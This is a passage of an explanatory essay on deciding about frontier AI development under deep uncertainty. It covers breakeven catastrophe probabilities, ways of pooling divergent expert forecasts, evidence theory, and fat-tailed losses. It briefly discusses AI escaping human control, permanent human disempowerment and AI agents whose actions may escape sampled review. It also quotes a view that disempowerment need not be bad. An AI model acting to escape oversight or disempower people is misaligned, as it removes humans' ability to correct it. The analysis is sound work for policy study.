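# Fat Tails, Ambiguity and Robust Decision Rules in the Economics of AI Catastrophe

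## The decision to be made and the standard way of making it

The economics of AI catastrophe is the study of how a society should weigh the gains from advanced artificial intelligence against the chance that it causes an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. The standard method in economics is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. But for AI, nobody can supply probabilities that a reasonable opponent would have to accept. Decision theorists have developed other rules for this situation. Some deal with ambiguity, which means having several credible probabilities and no way to settle which is right. Robust rules guard against the possibility that the model itself is wrong. A related worry, about fat tails, is that the rarest and worst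 outcomes may dominate any average.

### What a government can choose

Suppose an analyst advises a government on frontier AI, the most capable systems, which a handful of companies build. The government can let development continue, slow it or pause it. Experts give the analyst little guidance. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates of the probability of AI doom that range from under 0.01 percent to over 95 percent.

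In 2026 the choice became practical. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported in July that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wanted the US government to have tools for slowing AI if needed. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, backed a slower pace, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg resisted a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump argued for pressing on because tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills in the US Congress, one still a discussion draft, that would let the government block dangerous models.

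"Slowing" can mean quite different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has listed four options, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds into an economic model:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all of a company's compute (its specialised chips and the data centres that run them) serving customers.
- Compute floors, which reserve minimum shares for customers and for published safety research. In the group's example these are 70 and 25 percent, so 5 percent remains for making models stronger.
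- A lag on the models that companies use for their own AI research, nine months in the example.
- A cap on danger, for instance a 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as outside assessors judge it. A constant hazard of that size adds up to about 11 percent over a year.

How much any of these increases safety depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan points out that nobody has measured that in units of danger avoided. But two options, continue or pause, are enough to set out the decision rules.

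### Expected utility and the breakeven probability

The standard method is called expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the people who live in it. It differs from money because an extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists usually capture this with a single parameter, relative risk aversion, written γ. The value of one more unit of consumption is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power γ. So when consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. The case of γ = 1 is called log utility because utility then rises with the logarithm of consumption.

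Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, explained how extinction fits into this scheme in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Economists write the welfare of a society as the sum of its utility over all future years, with later years discounted. In an ordinary disaster, consumption drops for a while and then recovers. To allow for extinction, Leigh multiplies each year's utility by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 ever after. Extinction therefore removes the utility of every later year from the sum, with no possibility of recovery.

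Now let A be the value of a future with safe advanced AI and B the value of a future without advanced AI, and set extinction at 0. If p is the probability of catastrophe, continuing has an expected utility of (1 − p) × A, while a perfectly safe pause has B. The two are equal when

p* = 1 − B/A.

This is the breakeven probability, p*. Expected utility favours continuing if the probability of catastrophe is below p* and pausing if it is above. Because p* depends only on how good the two futures are, an analyst can calculate it first and then judge whether the probability of catastrophe is higher or lower, which is sometimes possible even when estimating that probability exactly is not.

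### Jones's benchmark

The model that later economists dispute most often is by Charles Jones of Stanford. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) is the journal version, and the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), sets out the calculations step by step.

In the simpler of two set-ups, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance per year of ending humanity. Once the planner stops, consumption stays at the level it has reached. (Formally, everything happens at once and "years" measure how intensively people use the technology.) The planner should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the expected loss from one more year equals the gain from 10 percent more consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about six in the United States today, where a year of life is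 worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and γ determines how fast. Under log utility, this ratio rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to move it from six to ten. That takes forty years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of surviving forty years with a 1 percent annual risk of extinction is about 67 percent. The planner therefore accepts a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the ratio reaches ten after consumption rises 57 percent, so the planner stops after four and a half years and the total risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, the total risk is 2 percent.

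The gap arises because utility has a ceiling whenever γ exceeds 1. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, annual utility equals 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Utility is 6 now and would be 6.98 after the 55-fold boom, and it could never exceed 7 however much consumption grew. Under log utility, which has no ceiling, the same boom raises utility from 6 to 10.

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble when AI is adopted, which yields breakeven probabilities directly. Without AI, the economy in the model grows at an ordinary 2 percent a year, and 1 percent of people die each year.

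| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth hardly moves the cutoff, but longer lives raise it substantially. If AI halved mortality, and so doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a planner with γ = 2 would accept a 29 percent chance of extinction. Lives saved and lives risked are measured in the same units, and the upper limit on utility from consumption applies to neither. The finding that a planner with γ = 2 is cautious therefore holds for a technology that makes people rich, but much less for one that also extends their lives.

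Growiec and Prettner's more recent cutoffs are far more severe. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, they find a breakeven probability of about 45 percent under log utility, which is close to Jones's result, but 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and roughly 0.001 percent at γ = 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table is correct.) Most of the gap comes from the starting value of life. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years' consumption, based on evidence of what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ = 2, a year of life is then worth some 47,000 years of consumption, and almost no gamble could be worth taking. This is very hard to reconcile with how people trade money against danger,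 so Jones's numbers are the better benchmark, although the direction of the result is the same in both.

Jones's most telling result for deciding without probabilities is how strongly the best policy depends on the assumed danger. If the danger in the simple set-up rises from 1 to 2 percent a year, one more year of AI is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five times consumption, and it is already worth six. The planner should therefore never switch the technology on, for any γ of 1 or more. Under log utility, this increase of one percentage point reduces the optimal use of AI from forty years to none. Jones calls both danger figures "completely made up" and adds that any honest range of uncertainty surely includes both.

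Jones also notes that the model leaves out safety research, which might lower the danger and so make it sensible to wait before using AI. Jones adds that the calculation treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would want lower cutoffs.

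### Four ways of not knowing

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people use the word "risk" for two different conditions. He kept "risk" for the condition in which the odds can be measured and used "uncertainty" for the one in which they can't. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent further distinguish doubts about which model is right from doubts about whether any of the models being considered is right.

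In a situation of risk, the probabilities are known, as they are at a roulette wheel. A few situations involving AI are like this. If a company's staff review a random 5 percent of the actions its AI agents take, any single action has a 95 percent chance of escaping review. Optimists and pessimists about AI can agree on that number because the company's own random draw determines it.

With ambiguity, the analyst has several wheels and does not know which one is spinning. Each wheel is a model that gives definite odds, but nothing determines how much weight each model should get. (Statisticians call such weights a prior, and the priors that a decision maker considers credible form a set of priors.) In Gan's model of AI pacing, for example, the equation for how safety research builds up protection includes a number for the productivity of that research. Given that number and a policy, the model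 yields a probability of catastrophe. A regulator who does not know the number must write the rules with a whole family of probabilities instead of one.

Misspecification is the possibility that every model under consideration is wrong. In Hansen and Sargent's terms, the doubt is now about the likelihood rather than the prior. The likelihood is the set of probabilities a model assigns to outcomes once all its parameters have values. Jones's simple model assumes that the risk is the same in each year of use. Suppose that the true risk is negligible for a decade and then jumps when AI systems pass some threshold of ability. No constant yearly risk would then make the formula correct, so an analyst who averaged over values from 1 to 2 percent would still be using the wrong model.

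The analyst may also be ignorant of some of the possible outcomes. Growiec and Prettner imagine an AI-run economy with side effects, perhaps from a pollutant, that look negligible at first but turn out to be lethal. Any example understates this problem a little, because someone has already thought of the outcome it describes.

Deep uncertainty is the usual umbrella term for ambiguity, misspecification and ignorance. Distinguishing the three matters because they call for different remedies. Asking more experts may help an analyst map the ambiguity, but it does nothing about misspecification if all the experts rely on the same faulty model.

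Some decision theorists deny that any of this should change how one chooses. They follow Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms still underpin expected utility. Under those axioms, a consistent person acts as if they assigned a single probability to each event, however weak the evidence for it. Such a person would average the competing forecasts and maximise expected utility as before. Leigh is more guarded in the Australian Treasury lecture, arguing that Knightian uncertainty makes expected values harder to use, but that a government that gave up on cost–benefit analysis would lose a disciplined way to account for what extinction destroys. That seems a fair reason to keep expected utility as the baseline. Numbers make it easier to judge whether averaging is good enough.

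### Three forecasts

Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, a world without advanced AI 100, and a world with safe advanced AI 110. The government can either pause, which by assumption is safe and yields 100, or continue, which yields an expected utility of 110 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that continuing leads to extinction. The breakeven value of p is 10/110, or about 9.1 percent.

Three groups of forecasters, all competent, put the probability of catastrophe at 1, 5 and 20 percent.

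| Probability of catastrophe | Value of continuing | Value of pausing | Better option if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108.9 | 100 | Continue |
| 5% | 104.5 | 100 | Continue |
| 20% | 88 | 100 | Pause |

The ambiguity matters here because the forecasts fall on both sides of the 9.1 percent breakeven. If all three were below it, continuing would be the better choice under every forecast, and the disagreement would not affect the decision.

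A follower of Savage who gives the forecasts equal weight gets an average probability of about 8.7 percent. Continuing then scores 100.5, half a point more than pausing. But if the weight on the 20 percent forecast rises from 33 to 36 percent, with the rest divided equally between the other two, pausing scores higher. The decision depends on which of those weights is used, and few people could defend choosing one over the other.

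The values are illustrative, not estimates. They are in units of utility, so they already account for the declining value of extra consumption. One can compare them with Jones's cutoffs by setting the value of a world without AI at 100 and calculating the value of a safe AI future that would produce each cutoff. At γ = 2 with 10 percent growth, that value is about 105. If mortality also halves, it is about 141, and near log utility, without the gain in mortality, it is about 154. A value of 110 is therefore towards the cautious end of this range, though somewhat higher than faster growth alone would justify at γ = 2.

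This example makes several simplifications that later sections remove. A pause may carry catastrophic risks of its own, so its value need not be a certain 100. Real forecasts are more varied than the three numbers used here, and all of the forecasters may be using a wrong model. Losses are measured on a fixed scale that stops at 0, so extreme losses cannot outweigh everything else. The government also chooses only once, learns nothing afterwards, and faces no developers who know more about their systems than it does.

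## Turning expert disagreement into a set of probabilities

Real forecasts vary more widely than the 1, 5 and 20 percent in the running example. Since 2022 several groups have asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is. The answers depend heavily on who answered, what counted as a catastrophe and the date by which it had to happen.

### How far the experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were specialists in AI and other dangers, and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither side had materially changed the other's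 mind. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Opinions within each group varied even more. According to Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph.

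AI Impacts, another research group, surveyed far more people but without the months of debate. Its October 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some were asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no time limit. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Others were asked for the chance of the same outcome happening because humans cannot control AI. This narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one, but 51 percent of respondents put it above 10 percent, compared with 47 percent for the wider event. Some of that gap may be chance, since different people answered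 each question, but naming a specific cause probably also makes the outcome easier to imagine.

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 percent (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 2026). In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a different outcome, a "catastrophe" in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

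| Who answered, and when | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Top quarter above 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half 0.25–12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | 47% of people above 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | Middle half 14–50%, full range 5–95% |
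| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% or 10% | Depends on slow or rapid AI progress |

The medians of 0.38 to 25 percent come from different groups of people and concern different events, so they don't form a trend. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk have also already decided that the risk is worth their time.

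Experts disagree partly about what kind of thing AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. According to Growiec and Prettner's summary of the survey, views on the danger also depended partly on exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the variation in forecasts across all their questions, most of which were not about catastrophe. About half came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An analyst who collects only best guesses misses that individual uncertainty.

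### Three averages of the same forecasts

The easiest response to disagreement is to combine the forecasts into one average, which can be done in several ways. Giving the forecasts equal weight, as before, produces the arithmetic mean, 8.7 percent. The median, or middle forecast, is 5 percent. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20 percent becomes 0.25. Multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root gives 0.051, which converts back to a probability of 4.9 percent.

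All three figures are below the 9.1 percent breakeven, so they all favour continuing. But they respond very differently to a fourth forecaster.

| Method | Three forecasts | Value of continuing (pausing = 100) | With a second forecast of 20% | With a forecast of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.7% | 100.5 | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 104.7 | 7.1% | 0.3% |
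| Median | 5% | 104.5 | 12.5% | 3% |

Under the arithmetic mean, adding any forecaster above 10.4 percent reverses the decision. The geometric mean is much less sensitive to one more pessimist, but an extreme optimist can pull it close to zero, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. The median depends on how many forecasters are on each side of the middle, not on how extreme they are. In the real data, the AI researchers' mean was 16.2 percent and their median was 5 percent, so if the breakeven were 9.1 percent, the mean would favour pausing and the median would favour continuing.

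There is a principled case for each mean. If exactly one of the three forecasters has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that person, then the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their forecasts. The geometric mean gives the same result whether the analyst averages the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. If the evidence doubles everyone's odds, for example, the geometric mean becomes 9.3 percent in either order, while the arithmetic mean becomes 14.9 percent if the analyst updates first and 16.0 percent if the analyst averages first. A government can't use either property to choose between the means unless it already knows how the forecasters came to disagree.

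### Whether to average at all

The best empirical argument for averaging is that it tends to improve accuracy. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those questions, the group median was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. A single probability also lets a finance ministry compare spending on AI safety with spending on pandemic preparedness, and choices based on the same probability will be consistent with each other.

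But averaging helps only where people make different mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared part with variance s² and a private part with variance v. If the private parts are independent, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of s² + v/n, so adding forecasters reduces only the second term. People who estimate extinction risk read many of the same papers and weigh the same few arguments, so the shared part may well be large. Accuracy on the 38 questions, which covered matters such as AI benchmarks and the cost of green hydrogen, had no significant correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

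Averaging can also produce an estimate that no expert holds. The chance of catastrophe may be close to 1 percent if AI is a controllable tool and close to 20 percent if it is an uncontrollable agent. An average of 8.7 percent fits neither case. Three forecasters who all said 8.7 percent would produce the same average, but disagreement gives a government a much stronger reason to find out which camp is right.

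Averaging forecasts and keeping every forecast are the two extremes of a range of methods. In *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (2011), Hervé Crès, Itzhak Gilboa and Nicolas Vieille considered a decision maker who consults several experts, each of whom may have a set of priors. The experts share the decision maker's values, and everyone judges an option by its lowest expected utility across their priors. They added a mild condition, that if every expert thinks one option is at least as good as another, the decision maker should agree. They proved that this is equivalent to having a set of acceptable weightings of the experts. The decision maker's set of priors then consists of all the averages that those weightings produce.

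In the three-forecast example, the pooled probability is 8.7 percent if only equal weights are allowed, and anywhere from 1 to 20 percent if every weighting is allowed. If each forecaster must get at least 20 percent of the weight, the range is 5.6 to 13.2 percent. Even if every weight must be between 30 and 40 percent, the range is 7.9 to 9.8 percent, which still includes the breakeven.

The theorem fits AI imperfectly because the experts may not share the government's values, or each other's. The safety leader who thought disempowerment might be acceptable disagreed about what counts as a loss, and weighting probabilities differently cannot resolve that disagreement.

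In *Decisions with Conflicting and Imprecise Information* (2013), Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud objected to combining experts' information before making the decision. Suppose two experts both say the risk is somewhere between 1 and 20 percent, while in a second pair, one expert says exactly 1 percent and the other exactly 20. An analyst who merges each pair's forecasts first may end up with the same range for both. But the first pair agree that they don't know the exact risk, while the second pair contradict each other. Gajdos and Vergnaud proposed a rule that lets a decision maker dislike conflict and imprecision to different degrees. To use it, a government would have to keep a record of each expert's forecast.

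### Belief and plausibility

Keeping such a record is easier if experts report how much they don't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking them for two quantities from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only the two blank sides rule a star out. The difference, 3/6, represents ignorance about the hidden sides. Someone who assumed the hidden sides were like the visible ones would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

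For AI, each expert gives three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. To get a single probability, Lohn divides C by C + N, which leaves ignorance out. An expert who says "25 percent" could therefore mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), where belief and plausibility are both 25 percent, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), where there is almost no evidence either way and the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7 percent.

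This can change what a disagreement appears to be about. In an earlier study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent. The sceptics' numbers might be (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group's (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). They would then agree about the evidence for danger and disagree about the evidence for safety. Nobody asked the two groups for these numbers, so this is only a possibility. If it were true, a regulator would have reason to study whether safeguards work before collecting more accounts of how AI might go wrong.

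Combining experts is harder. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and 85 percent certain of safety, and another is 20 and 80 percent certain. To combine them, one multiplies their numbers:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- They conflict: the remaining 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility both equal 0.03/0.71, or about 4 percent. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3 percent and plausibility is 32 percent. If the experts had meant the other 85 and 80 percent as ignorance, there would be no conflict, and belief would be 32 percent and plausibility 100 percent.

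Forecasts of 1, 5 and 20 percent give even stranger results. If the forecasters assign no probability to ignorance, Dempster's rule puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in 7,500, far below the lowest forecast. If they assign all the remaining probability to ignorance, belief in catastrophe is 25 percent, which is above the highest. The first figure is so low because Dempster's rule assumes that each expert brings independent evidence, so three experts who all think catastrophe unlikely reinforce each other. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. With no ignorance and equal weights, it gives the same answer as the geometric mean of the odds, 4.9 percent.

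Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxes and that people may be no better at judging belief than probability. The questions put to experts seem more useful than the rules for combining their answers. A single expert's range from belief to plausibility is a small set of priors, and a government can collect these ranges without merging them. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may no longer work as lower and upper limits on a probability once conflicting experts' judgments are combined.

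### Who belongs in the set

The result of any decision rule that uses a set of priors depends on which priors are included. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) suggests a way to choose them. It fully includes "structured" models, which have scientific or other substantive reasoning behind them. Other probability distributions serve only as protection against error in the structured models, and they count for less the further they are from the nearest one. For AI forecasts, this would mean including a probability that comes with an account of how catastrophe happens, or why it doesn't, and excluding a number given without one. The test should apply equally to forecasts of 0.01 percent and 95 percent.

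Forecasts must also assume that development continues, because the government needs to know how likely catastrophe is in that case. Most surveys don't specify a policy. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that governments stop AI in time, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if they don't. If stopping is safe, that forecaster will report 10 percent, but the analyst needs the 20 percent figure. The 2026 survey of AI experts has a different problem, because it would not count a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe if it killed nobody.

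The analyst should build the set from distinct models rather than individual forecasters. Ten forecasters who all rely on the same argument should contribute one probability to the set, or perhaps a range if they disagree about how strong the argument is.

Track records help less than one would hope. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6 percent. These results are a reason not to let superforecasters overrule AI experts on how fast AI will improve. But short-run accuracy had little to do with views on extinction, so the results don't show whether 1 or 20 percent is closer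 to the truth.

If anyone can add a forecast, the set soon becomes useless or easy to manipulate. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues start from a cautious ranking that places one option above another only if it does at least as well under every model in the set. With forecasts of 1 and 5 percent, continuing ranks higher. Adding one credible forecast of 20 percent leaves the two options unranked, and adding more forecasts can never restore the ranking. Under a rule that judges each option by its worst credible case, anyone who gets a forecast above 9.1 percent into the set can block continuing, while adding a forecast of 0.01 percent has no effect.

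A government could limit this by ignoring extreme answers and keeping the middle half of a panel, but then the choice of panel may decide the policy. If the breakeven is 9.1 percent, and we ignore the differences between the questions, the middle half of the superforecasters' forecasts would all support continuing, the middle half of the safety leaders' would all support pausing, and those of the AI experts of 2022 would be split. One reader of the safety leaders' survey thought that the people invited represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and another listed several schools of thought that needed better representation. Self-selection can push the numbers higher still. Before a public event at Harvard, the average answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey of researchers was 50.5 percent. It is safer to set and publish the rules for choosing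 a panel before anybody knows which forecasts they will let in.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use these forecasts at all. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster therefore has to be able to justify the probability to a sceptic.

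Past cases or a reliable theory can justify a probability. Insurers know how often drivers crash because there have been many similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no precedent. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governance will develop. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

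A forecaster's record, which is often why people trust their judgement, provides very little evidence of how well they forecast rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good except that the rival never gives a probability below 1 percent, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart confidently with one standard scoring method, and about a trillion with another. A habit of greatly exaggerating small risks would therefore go unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that such exaggeration is common, partly because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it.

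Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that governments have long regulated dangers they could not measure precisely, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. If they could act only on beliefs that no reasonable person rejects, many existing laws would have to be repealed. Tokson also thinks that AI forecasts are better supported than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. One can get an overall probability by multiplying three separate estimates: the chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans, the chance that it acts against human interests, and the chance that it then wipes people out. Each estimate can draw on some relevant history, such as AI systems that have already behaved in unintended ways, and species that died out after a more capable one arrived.

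Tokson overstates one piece of evidence by saying that a majority of AI experts put the risk of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. In the AI Impacts survey, the share above 10 percent was between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the wording. Breaking the problem into three steps does not remove the disagreement either. If credible estimates for each step run from 20 to 80 percent, their product runs from 0.8 to 51 percent. But the breakdown does provide reasons that others can examine, which Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing.

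Their argument is a good reason not to rely on a single number such as 8.7 percent, but a weaker reason to let development continue, because that choice also needs a justification. In the running example, a government that lets development continue on expected-utility grounds is implicitly assuming that the risk is below 9.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a view about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and people who would die in a catastrophe might reasonably reject it. The essay ends by recommending policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and still do some good if the danger is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies should also be required to do some good if the danger is high.

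## Testing whether extreme losses dominate the calculation

In the running example, extinction has a utility of 0 and no outcome is worse. Many disasters have no such natural limit. If losses can keep growing, and nobody knows how quickly larger losses become rare, the average loss may depend almost entirely on outcomes nobody has seen. An analyst should check for this before trusting any expected value.

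Whether extreme losses dominate the calculation depends on the tail of the probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. As outcomes get more extreme, probability falls at least exponentially in a thin tail and more slowly in a fat one. Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) compares one distribution of each kind for global warming this century. Both give about a 10 percent chance of 4.5°C or more, but the chance of 20°C or more is 0.0045 percent with the thin tail and 1.7 percent with the fat one. Pindyck knew of no data that could settle which distribution is right.

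### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that ignorance alone can make a tail fat, a result he called the dismal theorem. The theorem concerns expected marginal utility, the value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption. This value determines how much a society should give up today to make the future slightly safer.

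Let today's consumption be 1, C be future consumption after all damage, and Y be the natural logarithm of C. When Y is −1, consumption is about 37 percent of today's, and each further drop of 1 in Y reduces it to about 37 percent of its previous level. With relative risk aversion γ, marginal utility is C^(−γ), or exp(−γY).

1. **An unknown scale.** Write Y = μ + sZ, where μ is a known average, Z is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is the scale that multiplies the shock. In the climate case, s roughly represents how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases. If Z follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and s is known, expected marginal utility is exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2), which is finite.
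2. **Learning from finite data.** Nobody knows s. The analyst starts with a prior proportional to s^(−k), where a higher k means a stronger initial belief that the scale is small, and then updates it on n observations. Very large scales become less likely, but their probability density still falls only as a power of s, roughly s^(−(n+k)).
3. **A fat-tailed prediction.** To predict Y, the analyst averages over every possible s. If Z is normal, this produces a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a bell curve, but its tails fall only as |Y|^(−(n+k)). Much the same happens if Z itself has strict limits, because an unknown scale can stretch any limit.
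4. **A race in the tail.** As Y becomes more negative, its probability falls as a power of |Y| while marginal utility rises exponentially. The exponential always wins in the end, so expected marginal utility is infinite for any positive γ and any finite amount of data.

More data only increase the size of the loss at which marginal utility starts to rise faster than probability falls. With γ = 2 and n + k = 20, the product of the two shrinks as Y falls to about −10, where consumption is about 1/22,000 of today's, and then grows without limit as Y falls further.

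Nobody could live on so little, so Weitzman adds a floor D, below which people die and utility is 0. The floor depends on the value of survival, V, which is the rate at which people demand extra consumption in return for accepting a small risk of death. When γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + V). Weitzman takes V to be about 100 for an individual life, which puts the floor at 1 percent of today's consumption. V is presumably much higher for civilisation, and if it is 1,000, the floor is 0.1 percent.

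Expected marginal utility is now finite, but Weitzman proves that it grows without limit as V rises, whatever the values of n and k, so a high enough V will outweigh any fixed amount of data. If V is fixed, enough data will bring the estimate close to the truth. The answer therefore depends on V, the value of civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

One of Weitzman's examples shows how much the choice of V matters. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With γ = 2 and V = 1,000, people should be willing to give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove that risk. The same formula gives 33 percent when V is 100 and 3 percent when V is 6, the value in Jones's calibration, which uses the same utility function. Much of the gap between 6 and 100 comes from units, because Jones compares a year of life with a year's consumption and Weitzman compares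 a whole life with a year's consumption.

Weitzman wrote about climate change but thought the theorem might also apply to perhaps half a dozen other dangers, including "runaway computer systems". He judged climate change more critical than any of them, but admitted this might be "little more than raw intuition". The paper defends that judgement for only two of the others. Natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations, which makes a disaster from modified crops less plausible, and astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past impacts. We have neither kind of reassurance about advanced AI, which has no long record and no well-tested theory that limits the damage.

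### What a floor does to the answer

A simpler example, with an assumed fat tail, shows how the floor works. Let consumption C be 1/x, where x follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, so x is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number t with probability t^(−1.5). A lower index means a fatter tail. With γ = 2, utility is −1/C, or −x, and marginal utility is 1/C², or x².

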